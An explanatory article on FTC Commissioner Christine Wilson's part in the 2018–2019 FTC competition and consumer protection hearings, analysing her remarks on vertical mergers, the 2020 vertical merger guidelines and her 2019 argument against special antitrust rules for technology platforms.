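# Christine S. Wilson and the FTC Hearings on Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century

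## The hearings and the sessions at which Wilson spoke

Christine S. Wilson is an American antitrust lawyer who served as a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2018 to 2023. She joined just as the agency was starting a long public review of its own work, the Hearings on Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century. Between September 2018 and June 2019 the FTC held fourteen hearings, mostly in Washington, to examine whether changes in business and technology called for changes in the law or in how the agency enforces it. Separate sessions covered big data (very large collections of data, often personal, that firms use to build, sell or target products), algorithms and artificial intelligence, and privacy. Wilson spoke at two hearings, one on mergers and one on international policy.

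### The FTC and the law it enforces

The FTC has two missions. It protects competition by policing mergers and monopolies, work it shares with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and it protects consumers by pursuing fraud, false advertising and the careless or dishonest handling of personal data.

As the law stood in 2018, five commissioners led the FTC. The president nominated them, the Senate confirmed them for seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The president also chose one of the five as chair. The chair picks the senior staff and largely decides what the agency works on, but has only one vote, and it takes a majority to bring a case, accept a settlement or issue a rule. The other commissioners have little power beyond their votes and a public platform, which is why their speeches and dissents matter so much.

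Section 5 of the FTC Act covers both competition and consumer protection. It bans unfair methods of competition, which include much of the conduct prohibited by the main antitrust statutes, the Sherman and Clayton Acts, and some conduct those statutes don't reach. It also bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. Under a test Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Because the United States had no general privacy statute, the FTC relied heavily on the ban on unfair and deceptive practices in privacy cases. When it announced Hearing #12, the FTC described its approach to privacy as case by case, using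 its general powers alongside narrower statutes on financial data, children's data and credit reports.

The antitrust statutes are short and general, so courts need a standard for applying them. For about forty years before the hearings, courts had used the consumer welfare standard, judging business conduct by its effect on consumers through price, output, quality and innovation. Under this standard, a merger that lets a firm raise its prices is a problem, but one that ruins smaller rivals because the combined firm is cheaper and better is not.

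Even people who accept the standard disagree about what to count. For Hearing #2, the FTC asked whether the law should use consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, less what they do pay) or total surplus, which adds the sellers' gains. A merger that costs buyers $10 million a year in higher prices but saves the merging firms $15 million in costs would fail if only consumer surplus counts and pass if total surplus does. For Hearing #3, the FTC raised a harder case in which output rises, so consumers seem to gain, but wages fall because fewer employers are competing for workers.

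### Why Simons called the hearings

Joseph Simons became chairman in May 2018 and announced the hearings on 20 June. At the opening session Simons (2018), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Joe Simons*, described them as a response to a weakening consensus on antitrust policy. From 1981 the agency had rebuilt its policy on microeconomics, following scholars such as Phil Areeda, Richard Posner and Robert Bork, who had concluded that many older court decisions condemned conduct that was good for the economy. The Clinton administration's enforcers largely kept to the same principles, which were generally accepted when Simons returned to the FTC in 2001.

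By 2018 that agreement faced two challenges. Some economists had found the American economy more concentrated and less competitive than it had been 20 or 30 years before, a period that roughly matches the turn to lighter enforcement. Other critics opposed the consumer welfare standard itself and wanted enforcers to weigh inequality, labour and excessive political power.

Jason Furman, an economist who had chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, put the first challenge to the opening panel that same morning. According to the transcript from the FTC (2018), Furman reported that concentration had risen in about 75 percent of industries. He conceded the standard objection that the industries in government statistics are not markets in the antitrust sense, but argued that the figures were still related to things worth explaining, such as weaker investment and higher markups. Some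 of the rise looked benign to him, because Walmart and then Amazon grew by running their supply chains better. He found technology platforms harder to judge. Network effects, the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it, may make one large producer efficient, much as a town needs only one water company. Furman observed that nobody would let the water company charge whatever it liked, but he denied that technology firms should face the same regulation as water. The hearing record (the transcripts, slides and public comments) therefore included the argument over special rules for such firms from the first morning.

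Simons said he had a very open mind about all this, and gave two episodes from antitrust history as reasons. In 1968 the Justice Department issued merger guidelines based on studies that had found harm at fairly low levels of concentration. Other economists were discrediting those studies at about the same time, and the agencies later relaxed their thresholds. In the 1990s the government lost a run of hospital merger cases and considered giving up on them. Instead the FTC studied past hospital mergers, showed that they had harmed competition, and revived its enforcement programme. Simons said economics should not be "a one-way ratchet" that only reduces enforcement.

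Simons was willing to hear arguments for going beyond the consumer welfare standard, but he wanted the question decided by evidence, above all empirical economics. A critic who thought antitrust policy had been wrong to rely on economics since 1981 would not have considered this test neutral.

### How the hearings worked and what came of them

The FTC modeled the hearings on a series that Robert Pitofsky, then its chairman, held in 1995 with the aim of "linking law enforcement with a continuing review of economic conditions". Those earlier hearings led to a 1996 staff report on competition policy in high-technology and global markets.

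Simons's hearings consisted of panels and written comments. Moderators, often FTC staff, questioned invited academics, practising lawyers, enforcement officials, and representatives of companies and advocacy groups. At the first hearing, audience members could also submit questions on cards. The agency webcast and transcribed every session. It took written comments on eleven topics before the series began, and by the opening day it had received more than 500, not counting duplicates. It then took comments on each session and, until 30 June 2019, on the whole series.

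This process produced a collection of arguments, some from interested parties. The FTC's panel on the business of big data at Hearing #6 included people from Pfizer, Garmin and Mastercard, an economist, and representatives of technology trade associations. The FTC also asked commenters to disclose who had paid for any research they submitted. A statement in the hearing record is therefore the view of the person who made it, and the FTC did not adopt it by publishing it.

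The schedule slipped several times. In January 2019, the FTC's *Hearings on Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* page still listed a total of 15 to 20 sessions, ending that month. A government shutdown then pushed the broadband hearing from January to March and the privacy hearing from February to April. The series ended in Omaha in June with its fourteenth session.

Simons hoped for "a new and improved consensus". The FTC described the practical aims more modestly, as gathering material for enforcement and policy guidance, improving investigations, and listing subjects that needed more study. On its final web page about the series, the FTC says only that the hearings "may have identified" such subjects. The page lists no concluding report like the one of 1996, but it does list a speech on "Hearings Output" that Simons gave at Fordham University in September 2019.

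Follow-up is easier to find on particular subjects. For Hearing #5, the FTC asked whether the antitrust agencies should publish guidelines on vertical mergers, which join firms at different stages of production, such as a drinks maker and its bottler. The FTC and the Justice Department issued such guidelines in June 2020, but the FTC withdrew them in September 2021 over the dissents of Wilson and a fellow Republican, Noah Phillips. Hearing #13 dealt with merger retrospectives, which are studies of what happened to a market after a past merger. The FTC held it expressly to guide its future research in that field, and the agency's economists announced a larger retrospective programme in September 2020. It is harder to say how much the testimony changed either policy, since the FTC already had a retrospective programme and the idea of vertical merger guidelines was decades old.

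### Who spoke where

Before becoming a commissioner, Wilson was chief of staff to Timothy Muris, who chaired the FTC from 2001 to 2004. Muris sat on the first panel of Hearing #1, on 13 September 2018. Wilson was still waiting for a seat on the commission that day, and the dean of Georgetown's law school, welcoming the audience, referred to Wilson as "commissioner nominee". Wilson took office later that month, when Maureen Ohlhausen left, and was a commissioner for twelve of the fourteen hearings.

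The table below draws on the FTC's agendas and its list of speeches. "None listed" means the FTC named no commissioner on the programme.

| Hearing | Date | Subject | Commissioners who gave remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 13 Sept 2018 | State of competition and consumer protection law; concentration; consumer data | Simons; Ohlhausen (panellist) |
| #2 | 21 Sept 2018 | State of antitrust law; buyer power | Slaughter, Ohlhausen |
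| #3 | 15–17 Oct 2018 | Technology platforms; purchases of young competitors; labour markets | Chopra |
| #4 | 23–24 Oct 2018 | Innovation and intellectual property | Slaughter |
| #5 | 1 Nov 2018 | Vertical mergers; consumer welfare standard | Phillips, **Wilson** |
| #6 | 6–8 Nov 2018 | Privacy, big data and competition | None listed |
| #7 | 13–14 Nov 2018 | Algorithms, AI and predictive analytics | None listed |
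| #8 | 6 Dec 2018 | Common ownership (investors holding shares in competing firms) | Phillips, Chopra |
| #9 | 11–12 Dec 2018 | Data security | Slaughter |
| #10 | 20 Mar 2019 | Broadband markets | None listed |
| #11 | 25–26 Mar 2019 | The FTC's international role | Simons, Phillips, **Wilson** |
| #12 | 9–10 Apr 2019 | Consumer privacy | Simons, Phillips, Slaughter |
| #13 | 12 Apr 2019 | Merger retrospectives | Simons, Slaughter |
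| #14 | 12 June 2019 | State enforcement; remedies; error costs | None listed |

Wilson closed Hearing #5 and, on the second day of Hearing #11, had a fifteen-minute slot that the FTC titled "Promoting Sound Policies for the Next Decade". Her role in Hearing #5 came about partly because a storm forced the FTC to postpone its sessions on vertical mergers and the consumer welfare standard from 14 September, when she was not yet a commissioner, to November.

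Wilson spoke at two hearings, which was low but not unusual. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter spoke at five, including the FTC's session on data security, and Simons and Phillips spoke at four each. Rohit Chopra, who was in office for the whole series, also spoke at only two, the second of which was the FTC's session on common ownership.

The agendas list no remarks by Wilson at the hearings on big data (#6), algorithms and AI (#7) or privacy (#12). This means little for the first two, because the FTC listed no commissioner at either. Bruce Hoffman, the head of the FTC's competition bureau, gave the opening remarks on the second day of Hearing #7. The agenda for Hearing #6 leaves two five-minute welcomes without a name, so a commissioner may have greeted the audience on one of those mornings, but there was no slot for a speech. At Hearing #12, three of the five commissioners spoke, but Wilson and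 Chopra did not. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain why Wilson did not speak, because the FTC's events calendar listed Wilson for a panel titled "What should a US Privacy Law Look Like?" on 2 April, a week before the hearing.

The absence matters because of what the FTC asked at those three sessions. For Hearing #6, it asked for views on remedies in data markets, including structural ones, which are orders to sell off or separate parts of a firm. For Hearing #7, it asked whether self-regulation and existing law were enough to deal with AI or new rules were needed. For Hearing #12, it asked what a federal privacy law should contain. Hearing #11 included a related case study on AI policy across borders, but that panel met on 25 March and Wilson spoke the next day.

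The agendas name only the speakers, and Wilson could have followed any session by webcast or read the transcript later. The FTC's list of speeches from the series is also an unreliable guide to who took part, because it omits both sets of remarks that Wilson gave.

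## What Wilson said at the hearings

Wilson spoke last at Hearing #5, on 1 November 2018, after a day of panels at Georgetown, where she had studied law. According to the transcript, the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), she called vertical mergers and the choice of welfare standard her two favourite subtopics in antitrust. She said she would cover only mergers so that people could get home for dinner, and would leave consumer welfare for "another day". She did not mention any technology platform, although the law professor Maurice Stucke, speaking on the consumer welfare panel that had just finished, had used his last minute to say that Google's purchase of the advertising firm DoubleClick and some of its other deals deserved a retrospective study.

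Wilson said there was "broad agreement" on three points: vertical merger policy needs a firm economic foundation, the facts of each case matter a great deal, and any remedy must preserve the competition that the merger would otherwise remove. The panellists disagreed about what the economics shows, specifically about two opposing effects of vertical mergers.

### Double markups and foreclosure

Double marginalization happens when a supplier charges a markup and its customer then adds another. Suppose a drinks maker produces syrup at a cost of $2 per crate of drinks and sells it to a bottler that has no other costs. At a price of P dollars per crate, shoppers buy 10 − P thousand crates. The drinks maker maximizes its profit by charging $6 per crate for the syrup. The bottler then maximizes its own profit by charging shoppers $8, and it sells 2,000 crates. The drinks maker earns $8,000 and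 the bottler earns $4,000.

If the two merge, syrup costs the combined firm only $2. Its most profitable price is now $6, at which it sells 4,000 crates and makes $16,000. Shoppers pay less and the owners earn more, because before the merger each firm ignored the sales that the other lost because of its markup. Antitrust lawyers call this the elimination of double marginalization, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that it is often a key factor when they evaluate vertical deals.

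If a second bottler buys the same syrup, the merged firm may gain by charging it more or cutting it off, since some of the rival's customers will switch to the merged firm's drinks. This is input foreclosure. In customer foreclosure, the merged bottler stops carrying a competing drinks maker's products. Daniel O'Brien, an economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, illustrated both at the hearing with AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which the Justice Department was challenging in court. Time Warner might charge Comcast more for its programmes, and AT&T might stop carrying Fox.

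### The dispute Wilson was closing

Steven Salop, a Georgetown economist, opened the day by arguing for new and tougher guidelines. Wilson knew the argument well because she had taken his classes and, as his research assistant, worked on the draft of an article on vertical mergers that he later published with Michael Riordan.

The guidelines then in force dated from 1984. Salop argued that a supplier already competes indirectly with its future merger partner, because the inputs it sells to the partner's rivals help keep their costs low. A vertical merger weakens or ends that competition, so he saw the harm as just as inherent as in a horizontal merger, which joins direct competitors. Salop accepted that vertical mergers can bring savings, but wanted the merging firms to prove them and to show that they could not get them by contract. In the drinks example, the firms could get the savings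 by contract if the drinks maker sold syrup at its $2 cost and charged the bottler a flat fee of $10,000. The bottler would then set the price at $6, both firms would earn more than before, and no rival would lose its supplier. For some deals, such as the purchase of a supplier known for undercutting the others, Salop suggested that the law might presume harm until the firms rebutted it.

O'Brien drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same economics. A supplier with more market power can hurt rivals more through foreclosure, but its merger with a customer also removes a larger double markup. In textbook models, he said, the second effect often outweighs the first. If market power justifies presuming harm when competitors merge, it seems to justify presuming benefit when a supplier merges with its customer. O'Brien tested several principles for guidelines, found a problem with each, and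 concluded that the agencies could safely write only very general guidelines.

The evidence was inconclusive. Margaret Slade of the University of British Columbia reported that about half of the studies of foreclosure had found it. Studies of the benefits overwhelmingly supported the theories that predict them, but most covered businesses that a few large firms do not dominate, such as fast food, hotels and trucking. Slade also described research on manufacturing in which half of upstream plants shipped nothing to their own firm's downstream units, which leaves less scope for either foreclosure or the benefits.

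*FTC Hearings #5*, a recap on the technology-policy blog Disruptive Competition Project, reports that Carl Shapiro of Berkeley and Jonathan Sallet of the Benton Foundation agreed with Salop on whether to write guidelines. Francine Lafontaine, a former head of the FTC's economics bureau, wanted more research first. Sharis Pozen of General Electric preferred something less than guidelines because there was no agreement on what they should contain.

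Wilson thanked Salop by name, but in her summary she leaned the other way. She described a long battle "slowly won" by those who thought vertical mergers less worrying. She also quoted a 2007 paper in which the US agencies had told the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that such mergers deserve "a stronger presumption of being efficient". She then reduced the dispute to two empirical questions, which were whether vertical mergers are more likely to bring savings that fully offset any harm, and whether firms need to merge to get those savings. Wilson said the answers would determine whether the agencies should "continue to believe" in the more lenient view.

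Salop had asked the second question that morning. But Wilson's wording keeps the lenient presumption until evidence overturns it, while Salop wanted the merging firms to bear the burden of proving their savings. When the evidence is as mixed as Slade's, who bears that burden could decide many cases. People who agree that policy needs an economic foundation can still disagree about where to place it.

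### Two cases from 2002

To illustrate her point about facts, Wilson cited two mergers from the summer of 2002, when she was Muris's chief of staff and Simons ran the FTC's competition bureau.

Cytyc wanted to buy Digene for $420 million. Cytyc sold 93 percent of the liquid Pap tests used in the United States to screen for cervical cancer, and its only active competitor was TriPath. Digene sold the country's only DNA test for HPV, the virus behind nearly all cervical cancers, and doctors used it to follow up unclear Pap results. Laboratories usually ran it on what was left of the Pap sample, and regulators had to approve this use for each brand of Pap test. The FTC concluded that a merged firm could shut out TriPath and block new competitors by limiting access to the HPV test. It also expected the HPV test to become a screening tool by itself and compete directly with Cytyc. The commissioners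 voted 5–0 to seek an injunction. The companies abandoned the deal before the agency filed its complaint, according to the FTC's *Commentary on Vertical Merger Enforcement* (2020).

The other case concerned software for designing computer chips. Synopsys had almost 90 percent of the market for "front-end" tools, which describe what a chip should do, and Avant! had about 40 percent for "back-end" tools, which lay out the circuits. The danger was that Synopsys would make it harder for other firms' back-end tools to work with its front-end ones. Wilson recalled that Simons had found too little evidence that Synopsys would have the incentive or ability to do so enough to harm consumers. Customers also liked the deal. The FTC closed the case without a remedy, again by a 5–0 vote.

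Cytyc and Synopsys had similar market shares, so a rule based on share alone would have treated their deals much alike, which supports Wilson's point. But the deals were less comparable than she made them sound, because Cytyc was also buying a likely future competitor, as she briefly acknowledged.

The Synopsys decision was also harder than her account suggests, and it rested mostly on predictions about how the company would behave. Wilson called the merger "proposed", but it had closed on 6 June, seven weeks before the FTC ended its investigation. Three of the five commissioners wrote separately. Leary (2002), in *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, said the matter had "not been easy" and had prompted intense debate. He saw good reason to believe that Synopsys had neither the incentive nor the intention to shut rivals out, so he did not need to decide how doing so would affect competition.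 He wanted the FTC to keep watching in case that forecast proved wrong. Anthony (2002), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony*, remained "uneasy" and asked customers and competitors to report what happened next.

### Remedies

Wilson's last point was about remedies for vertical mergers that look harmful. The FTC had usually imposed rules on conduct, such as firewalls to keep rivals' confidential information from parts of the merged firm that could misuse it, or duties to treat rivals and affiliates alike. It had recently used both when it let the defence contractor Northrop Grumman buy Orbital ATK. Makan Delrahim, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, preferred structural remedies. Wilson did not take a side, saying that the right remedy depends on the likely effects, which are an empirical question.

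One of Wilson's examples was Coke's and Pepsi's purchases of their bottlers. She mentioned the firewalls under which the FTC had allowed both deals, but not what happened to prices afterwards. Salop, discussing the same deals that morning, had cited a study by Fernando Luco and Guillermo Marshall. It found that the prices of Coke and Pepsi fell after the deals, as the theory of double markups predicts, while the prices of Dr Pepper and 7-Up, which the same bottlers also handled, rose. A firewall controls information and does not directly affect prices, so the study is relevant to whether the remedy fitted the harm.

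### Hearing #11

In her second appearance, on 26 March 2019, Wilson introduced a panel on policy for the next decade. *FTC Hearings #11* (Chubb, 2019) reports that she described how international enforcement had changed over her career and said antitrust law was at an inflection point on several issues, including the proper standards for judging harm and for judging an agency's success. She was returning to the subject she had put off in November, at least as an open question.

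The Disruptive Competition Project's *FTC Hearings #11* reports that Wilson linked the hearing to a growing international debate over whether and how to revise antitrust law for the digital economy. She said that American rules "may have repercussions abroad" and that foreign rules may affect the United States. She also said that comparing notes with other agencies would help each sharpen its own analysis and show where they could collaborate or, "if appropriate", converge. Neither recap reports her saying which standard she preferred or what should change for digital markets. Two days later, in a speech on 28 March, she argued against special rules for technology firms.

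At the previous day's panel on AI, Marcela Mattiuzzo, a Brazilian lawyer, described a conflict that any agency with the FTC's two missions would face. Making a dominant firm share its database might help competitors, but consumers don't want more companies holding their data. Neither recap includes any comment from Wilson on that discussion.

### The 2020 guidelines and their withdrawal

The commissioners soon split over vertical mergers, voting 3–2 in January 2019 to let Staples, the office supplies retailer, buy the wholesaler Essendant subject to a firewall. In *Remarks for “Merger Control in USA” Panel*, Wilson (2020) recalled that Slaughter had used the case to warn that vertical mergers can be at least as harmful as horizontal ones, while Wilson herself had argued for relying on what the agencies had already learned from economics. Wilson later supported a challenge to one vertical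 merger, Illumina's purchase of Grail.

The FTC and the Justice Department published draft guidelines in January 2020, and Wilson said they came "in part as a result of those hearings". This is her most direct claim that Hearing #5 had an influence. The claim is plausible, but Delrahim had announced two days before the hearing that he would write new guidelines.

Wilson had three objections to the draft. It understated the benefit of removing double markups. It did not reflect how closely that benefit is tied to the risk of foreclosure, since both arise when two firms start maximising a joint profit. It also presumed that mergers below certain market shares were safe, without an economic basis for those thresholds. Slade had asked for roughly this kind of safety zone at the hearing. The final version, issued on 30 June 2020, satisfied Wilson on all three points, and JD Supra, a legal news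 site, reported that the safety zone had been removed. Wilson voted for the final version, while Slaughter and Chopra voted against it.

By October 2020 Wilson sounded surer than she had at Georgetown, saying the evidence indicated that the typical vertical merger does not harm competition. Most of the research in her footnotes dates from 1995 to 2007, so it already existed when she called the question open. She added a comment from the hearing record by the Global Antitrust Institute at George Mason University, which reviewed eleven studies and counted nine or ten as showing that vertical integration had improved welfare or left it unchanged. She also cited slides by Lafontaine and by Salop, using Salop's to support a benefit of vertical mergers without mentioning his case for tougher enforcement.

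Lina Khan became chair in June 2021, and on 15 September the FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidelines. Khan, Chopra and Slaughter (2021), in *Withdrawal of the Vertical Merger Guidelines*, granted that the guidelines were much better than those of 1984 but objected to their treatment of savings. The Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the majority read it as making no exception for efficient ones. They also argued that the theory of double markups holds only in very specific conditions, where one single-product monopoly buys another in the same supply chain, both charge monopoly prices, and each unit of output needs a fixed amount of the input. The made-up drinks case meets all these conditions, which partly explains its neat result.

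The majority cited real mergers after which prices rose. Prices and medical spending increased after hospitals bought physician groups, and AT&T began raising prices after predicting that buying DirecTV would push them down. These examples justify doubt about the savings promised in a particular deal, but they do not show that the theory requires two monopolies. O'Brien had testified that market power was enough to create some downward pressure on prices.

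*Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) answered that courts do weigh a merger's benefits against its harms, citing a 2019 opinion by Chopra as an example. Phillips and Wilson complained that the majority had withdrawn the guidelines without public input or a replacement, while businesses were trying to repair supply chains after the pandemic. Carl Shapiro, who had called for new guidelines at Hearing #5, wrote with the law professor Herbert Hovenkamp that the withdrawal made sense in some respects, since guidelines should reflect what an agency actually does. But they found parts of it very worrying, starting with the fact that the Justice Department had kept the guidelines in place.

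Only the dissenters mentioned the hearings. They listed them among the sources of public input behind the guidelines, used the Global Antitrust Institute's comment again, and cited Wilson's closing remarks for the definition of a vertical merger. The majority relied heavily on two economists who had testified at the hearings, Salop and Slade. It cited Salop's work repeatedly and took its account of the limits of double marginalization from a 2020 article that Slade co-wrote. The dissenters drew on both economists too, quoting a 2007 survey by Lafontaine and Slade, which found the net effect of vertical integration positive in many industries, and a 1995 reply in which Riordan and Salop defended the article that Wilson had helped to research.

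## Wilson's use of the hearing record against special rules for technology firms, 2019

On 28 March 2019, two days after her remarks at Hearing #11, Wilson spoke in Washington at a conference of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms. In *All (Industries) in the Same Boat*, Wilson (2019) argued emphatically that high-technology markets do not need special antitrust rules. She rejected proposals to use antitrust law to protect privacy even where competition does not suffer, to write special antitrust rules for big data, and to break up large platforms.

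For the second and third, she cited testimony from Hearing #6, all of it from pages 9 to 24 of the FTC's transcript for 7 November 2018 (her footnotes give the date as 6 November). Those pages contain opening statements from the day's first panel, on the antitrust analysis of data. Wilson cited nothing from the discussion that followed or from the next panel, on remedies.

### Privacy and Google/DoubleClick

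Wilson argued from history against using antitrust to protect privacy. American antitrust law grew out of fear that large trusts would overcharge consumers. Privacy law had other origins, including limits on government searches, lawsuits prompted by portable cameras and gossip newspapers, and a 1970 statute on credit reports. The FTC could already pursue privacy violations directly under Section 5 and several narrower laws, so Wilson saw no need to "shoehorn" privacy into competition analysis. She also supported a federal privacy law but left that topic for another time.

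Wilson did accept that if two firms compete for customers by offering better privacy, a merger between them could make the product worse, and that antitrust law could count this as harm. She said the FTC had never brought a competition case on that basis.

Her main example was Google's purchase of DoubleClick, which the FTC cleared in 2007. The Commission said that merger review exists only to stop deals that harm competition. It considered whether this deal would weaken competition over privacy and found no evidence that it would. When Facebook bought WhatsApp, the FTC's competition staff cleared the merger, and its consumer protection staff separately wrote to the companies about WhatsApp's existing privacy promises.

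Wilson took much of this argument from a 2015 article by Maureen Ohlhausen and Alex Okuliar. Okuliar had presented it on the Hearing #6 panel, where he added that blocking a merger over privacy would not stop the two firms from sharing the same data by contract.

Allen Grunes, a former Justice Department lawyer, told that panel that Google/DoubleClick showed what happens when merger enforcement is weak. Google knew where people went from its search pages, and DoubleClick knew where they went elsewhere on the web. He said combining the two was "potentially game over" for competition. He also complained that the FTC had relegated the objections of competitors, who probably knew the market best, to a footnote. Wilson cited Grunes later in her speech but left out this criticism, though one of her footnotes mentioned Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour's dissent. The omission matters because Grunes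 thought the FTC had misjudged competition, the question Wilson wanted it to ask, and was not asking it to protect privacy for its own sake.

### What Baye and Baker said about big data

Wilson said she agreed with presenters at the hearing that anyone who wants to use antitrust law to restrain big data must show harm to competition. She named Michael Baye of Indiana University and Jonathan Baker of American University, both former heads of the FTC's economics bureau. By her account, they had described how big data could, "at least theoretically", harm competition by raising barriers to entry or reducing a product's quality. She added that Baker had set out several theories but had said that they "are purely hypothetical".

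Baye's testimony supports Wilson well. He said the word "big" makes data sound sinister and asked for theories that economists could test. A merger might weaken data security because the two platforms no longer compete on it, or improve it because one large firm can protect data more cheaply. He also said that a firm does not harm competition merely by using data to extract more money from its own customers.

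Baker's remarks support Wilson's argument less well. He listed entry barriers and privacy among the usual concerns, then focused on one that Wilson's summary omits, the use of data to drive out rivals or make them compete less aggressively. To illustrate his idea with invented numbers, suppose a dominant online shop has 900,000 customers and a rival has 100,000. A $5 discount for everybody would cost the dominant shop $4.5 million on its existing customers. If its data can identify the rival's customers, it can offer the discount to them alone. The rival lacks the data to respond in the same way, so it may compete less aggressively, or raise its prices because new customers now cost more to win. Shoppers on both sites could end up paying more.

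Baker told this story about Amazon but called its application to the company hypothetical, saying he had no idea whether Amazon did any of it. Wilson treated this disclaimer about one company's conduct as a qualification of the theories themselves.

Later in the session, a moderator asked Baker how the law would analyse such discounts. He replied that his theory was "well within the four corners" of how antitrust treats exclusionary conduct. That would have helped Wilson, since it suggests that existing law can address the problem. But he also said that the agencies' merger guidelines had not properly developed such theories. His testimony is therefore decent support for the view that big data needs no separate body of law, though it gives little reason to dismiss concerns about big data.

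Others in the hearing record backed Wilson more directly, though she did not cite them. Daniel Sokol, a law professor at the University of Florida, said that neither American nor European authorities had ever blocked a deal because of a data barrier. Grunes and Baker offered a counterexample, the Justice Department's successful challenge to a merger involving Bazaarvoice, whose business was customer ratings and reviews. Sokol thought damaging internal documents had decided that case. Okuliar said the agencies had examined data deals many times without changing their methods, because "it's really just data". ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wrote in a comment to the FTC that the basic policy questions had not been new even in the 1990s.

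### Is data an input like any other?

Wilson herself argued that online services use data much as manufacturers use raw materials. The agencies have long experience with firms that control something their rivals need, as in the foreclosure cases she had discussed at Hearing #5. She thought cases where data is itself the product were familiar too, and gave the example of CCC and Mitchell's 2008 attempt to merge. Both sold "estimatics", databases that car insurers and repair shops use. The FTC analysed the deal in the ordinary way and in March 2009 won a court order stopping it.

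CCC/Mitchell shows that ordinary merger analysis works when two firms sell competing databases. It is less useful for a search engine or a social network. Even Sokol drew this distinction when the hearing panel discussed a merger of financial-data companies whose records went back about a century. He said such archives were "not what these hearings are about". The concern was information that firms gather daily or by the minute.

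Grunes argued that an algorithm learns from use, so more data makes a better product. If the better product then attracts more users, a newcomer may never catch up. Steel has no such feedback, because it does not get better when a carmaker sells more cars. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at the University of Maryland, told the remedies panel that a very large data advantage can become "self-reinforcing and almost insuperable", which made data very different from what earlier cases had dealt with.

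The strength of the feedback remains an empirical question. Baye recalled a debate between Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, and Susan Athey, then Microsoft's. Varian held that a search engine does not need an enormous number of searches to give good results. Athey replied that this is true of common searches but not of rare ones, where a smaller engine has too few examples to learn from. Baker said someone would have to work out the actual economies of scale before deciding how antitrust should respond.

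Either answer is consistent with Wilson's position, since antitrust has long dealt with economies of scale. But the answer affects how long enforcers can safely wait to act, and her speech was weakest on that point.

### Tipping and break-ups

Senator Elizabeth Warren had published a plan on 8 March to break up the largest platforms. It would apply to companies with at least $25 billion in annual global revenue that run an online marketplace, an exchange or a platform connecting third parties. Such a company could not own both the platform and a business that uses it. Amazon, for instance, would have to separate its marketplace from Amazon Basics, its own line of goods. The platforms would also have to treat users fairly and could not pass data to third parties. Firms with revenue between $90 million and $25 billion would have to treat users fairly but would not have to separate their businesses.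 Wilson said the plan would break up "essentially any online business" above the threshold, a broader description than the text she quoted in her footnotes supports.

She also challenged a report to the British government by a panel under Jason Furman, the economist who had compared platforms to a water company at Hearing #1. The Furman panel argued that many digital markets are prone to tipping, a move towards a single dominant firm, often because of network effects. It did not think the prospect of a new firm displacing the winner would solve the problem by itself. Its recommendations included a special regulator, a code of conduct, a "strategic market status" for the very largest firms, and wider use of interim orders while cases were under way. Wilson discussed the report alongside Warren's plan because both treat platforms as special, but the measures she listed from the report did not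 include break-ups.

The best argument for acting early is that courts cannot easily undo tipping. Grunes made it on the same transcript page that Wilson cited, saying that if the government waits until a market has tipped, it cannot restore the lost competition. He added that data lets a platform spot a promising rival early and buy or copy it, so enforcers need to move earlier too.

Wilson cited Grunes only to show that concerns about tipping came up at the hearing. She replied that network effects are not new, since railroads and landline telephones have them and so did Microsoft's market in the 1990s. That is true, but Congress put both railroads and telephones under special regulators, so they are poor examples of industries that needed no special rules. She also said that time usually works better than years of litigation, because markets often evolve in ways that erode a monopoly,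 but she gave no example of a platform market where this had happened.

Her evidence on break-ups was more substantial. The economist Robert Crandall had studied nine cases, mostly about monopolization, in which courts imposed structural remedies. Apart from the break-up of AT&T, he found "very little evidence" that they had increased competition, raised output or lowered prices. In a later paper on IBM, AT&T and Microsoft, Crandall and Charles Jackson concluded that fast change in those industries made remedies hard to design.

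The AT&T exception deserves more attention than Wilson gave it. The one clear success in Crandall's study involved a telephone network, and Wilson herself listed telephones among the older industries with network effects. But AT&T is only one case, and it could be divided between local and long-distance service, while a search engine may have no such obvious place to split it.

Wilson also described two cases that the government dropped in 1982. The FTC had spent ten years and more than $6 million trying to split three cereal makers into as many as twelve firms, and the Justice Department had pursued IBM for 13 years. Neither case reached a remedy, so they are evidence of how long and expensive such litigation can be, but not of how break-ups turn out. Warren's plan would avoid much of that time and expense by having Congress order the separation. Wilson objected that the plan assumes guilt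 and that the government should first have to prove a violation before an impartial judge.

The remedies panel at Hearing #6 had spent much of its time on options between a break-up and doing nothing. Kevin Bankston of New America's Open Technology Institute wanted Congress to give people a right to move their data between services. He also wanted the FTC to consider requiring merging firms to make their services work with competitors', as regulators had done with AOL's instant messenger when AOL merged with Time Warner. Andrew Gavil, a Howard University law professor, agreed with Wilson that courts make structural remedies hard to win, and concluded that the FTC should put more effort into shaping legislation and industry standards before rivals disappear.

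### What the state attorneys general concluded

State officials took up the same questions in June at Hearing #14, the last of the FTC's hearings. In *Public Comments of 43 State Attorneys General* (2019), which the National Association of Attorneys General sent to the FTC for that hearing, officials from both parties used some of the same material as Wilson but reached nearly opposite conclusions.

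The attorneys general began with the risk that antitrust enforcers will wrongly condemn good conduct or wrongly allow bad conduct. American policy had come to put more weight on avoiding the first error, on the theory that the market will eventually correct the second. They argued that such correction is much less likely where there are network effects, and quoted scholars who had observed that Microsoft's operating system still had no effective challenger years after the government won its case. Wilson had cited the same case in saying that leaving Microsoft whole "may have been for the best".

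Wilson and NAAG also read Google/DoubleClick differently. Wilson used the FTC's 2007 statement to show that privacy has no independent place in merger review. NAAG cited it as a case in which the FTC had considered privacy as part of competition, and urged the agency to do so routinely in platform mergers.

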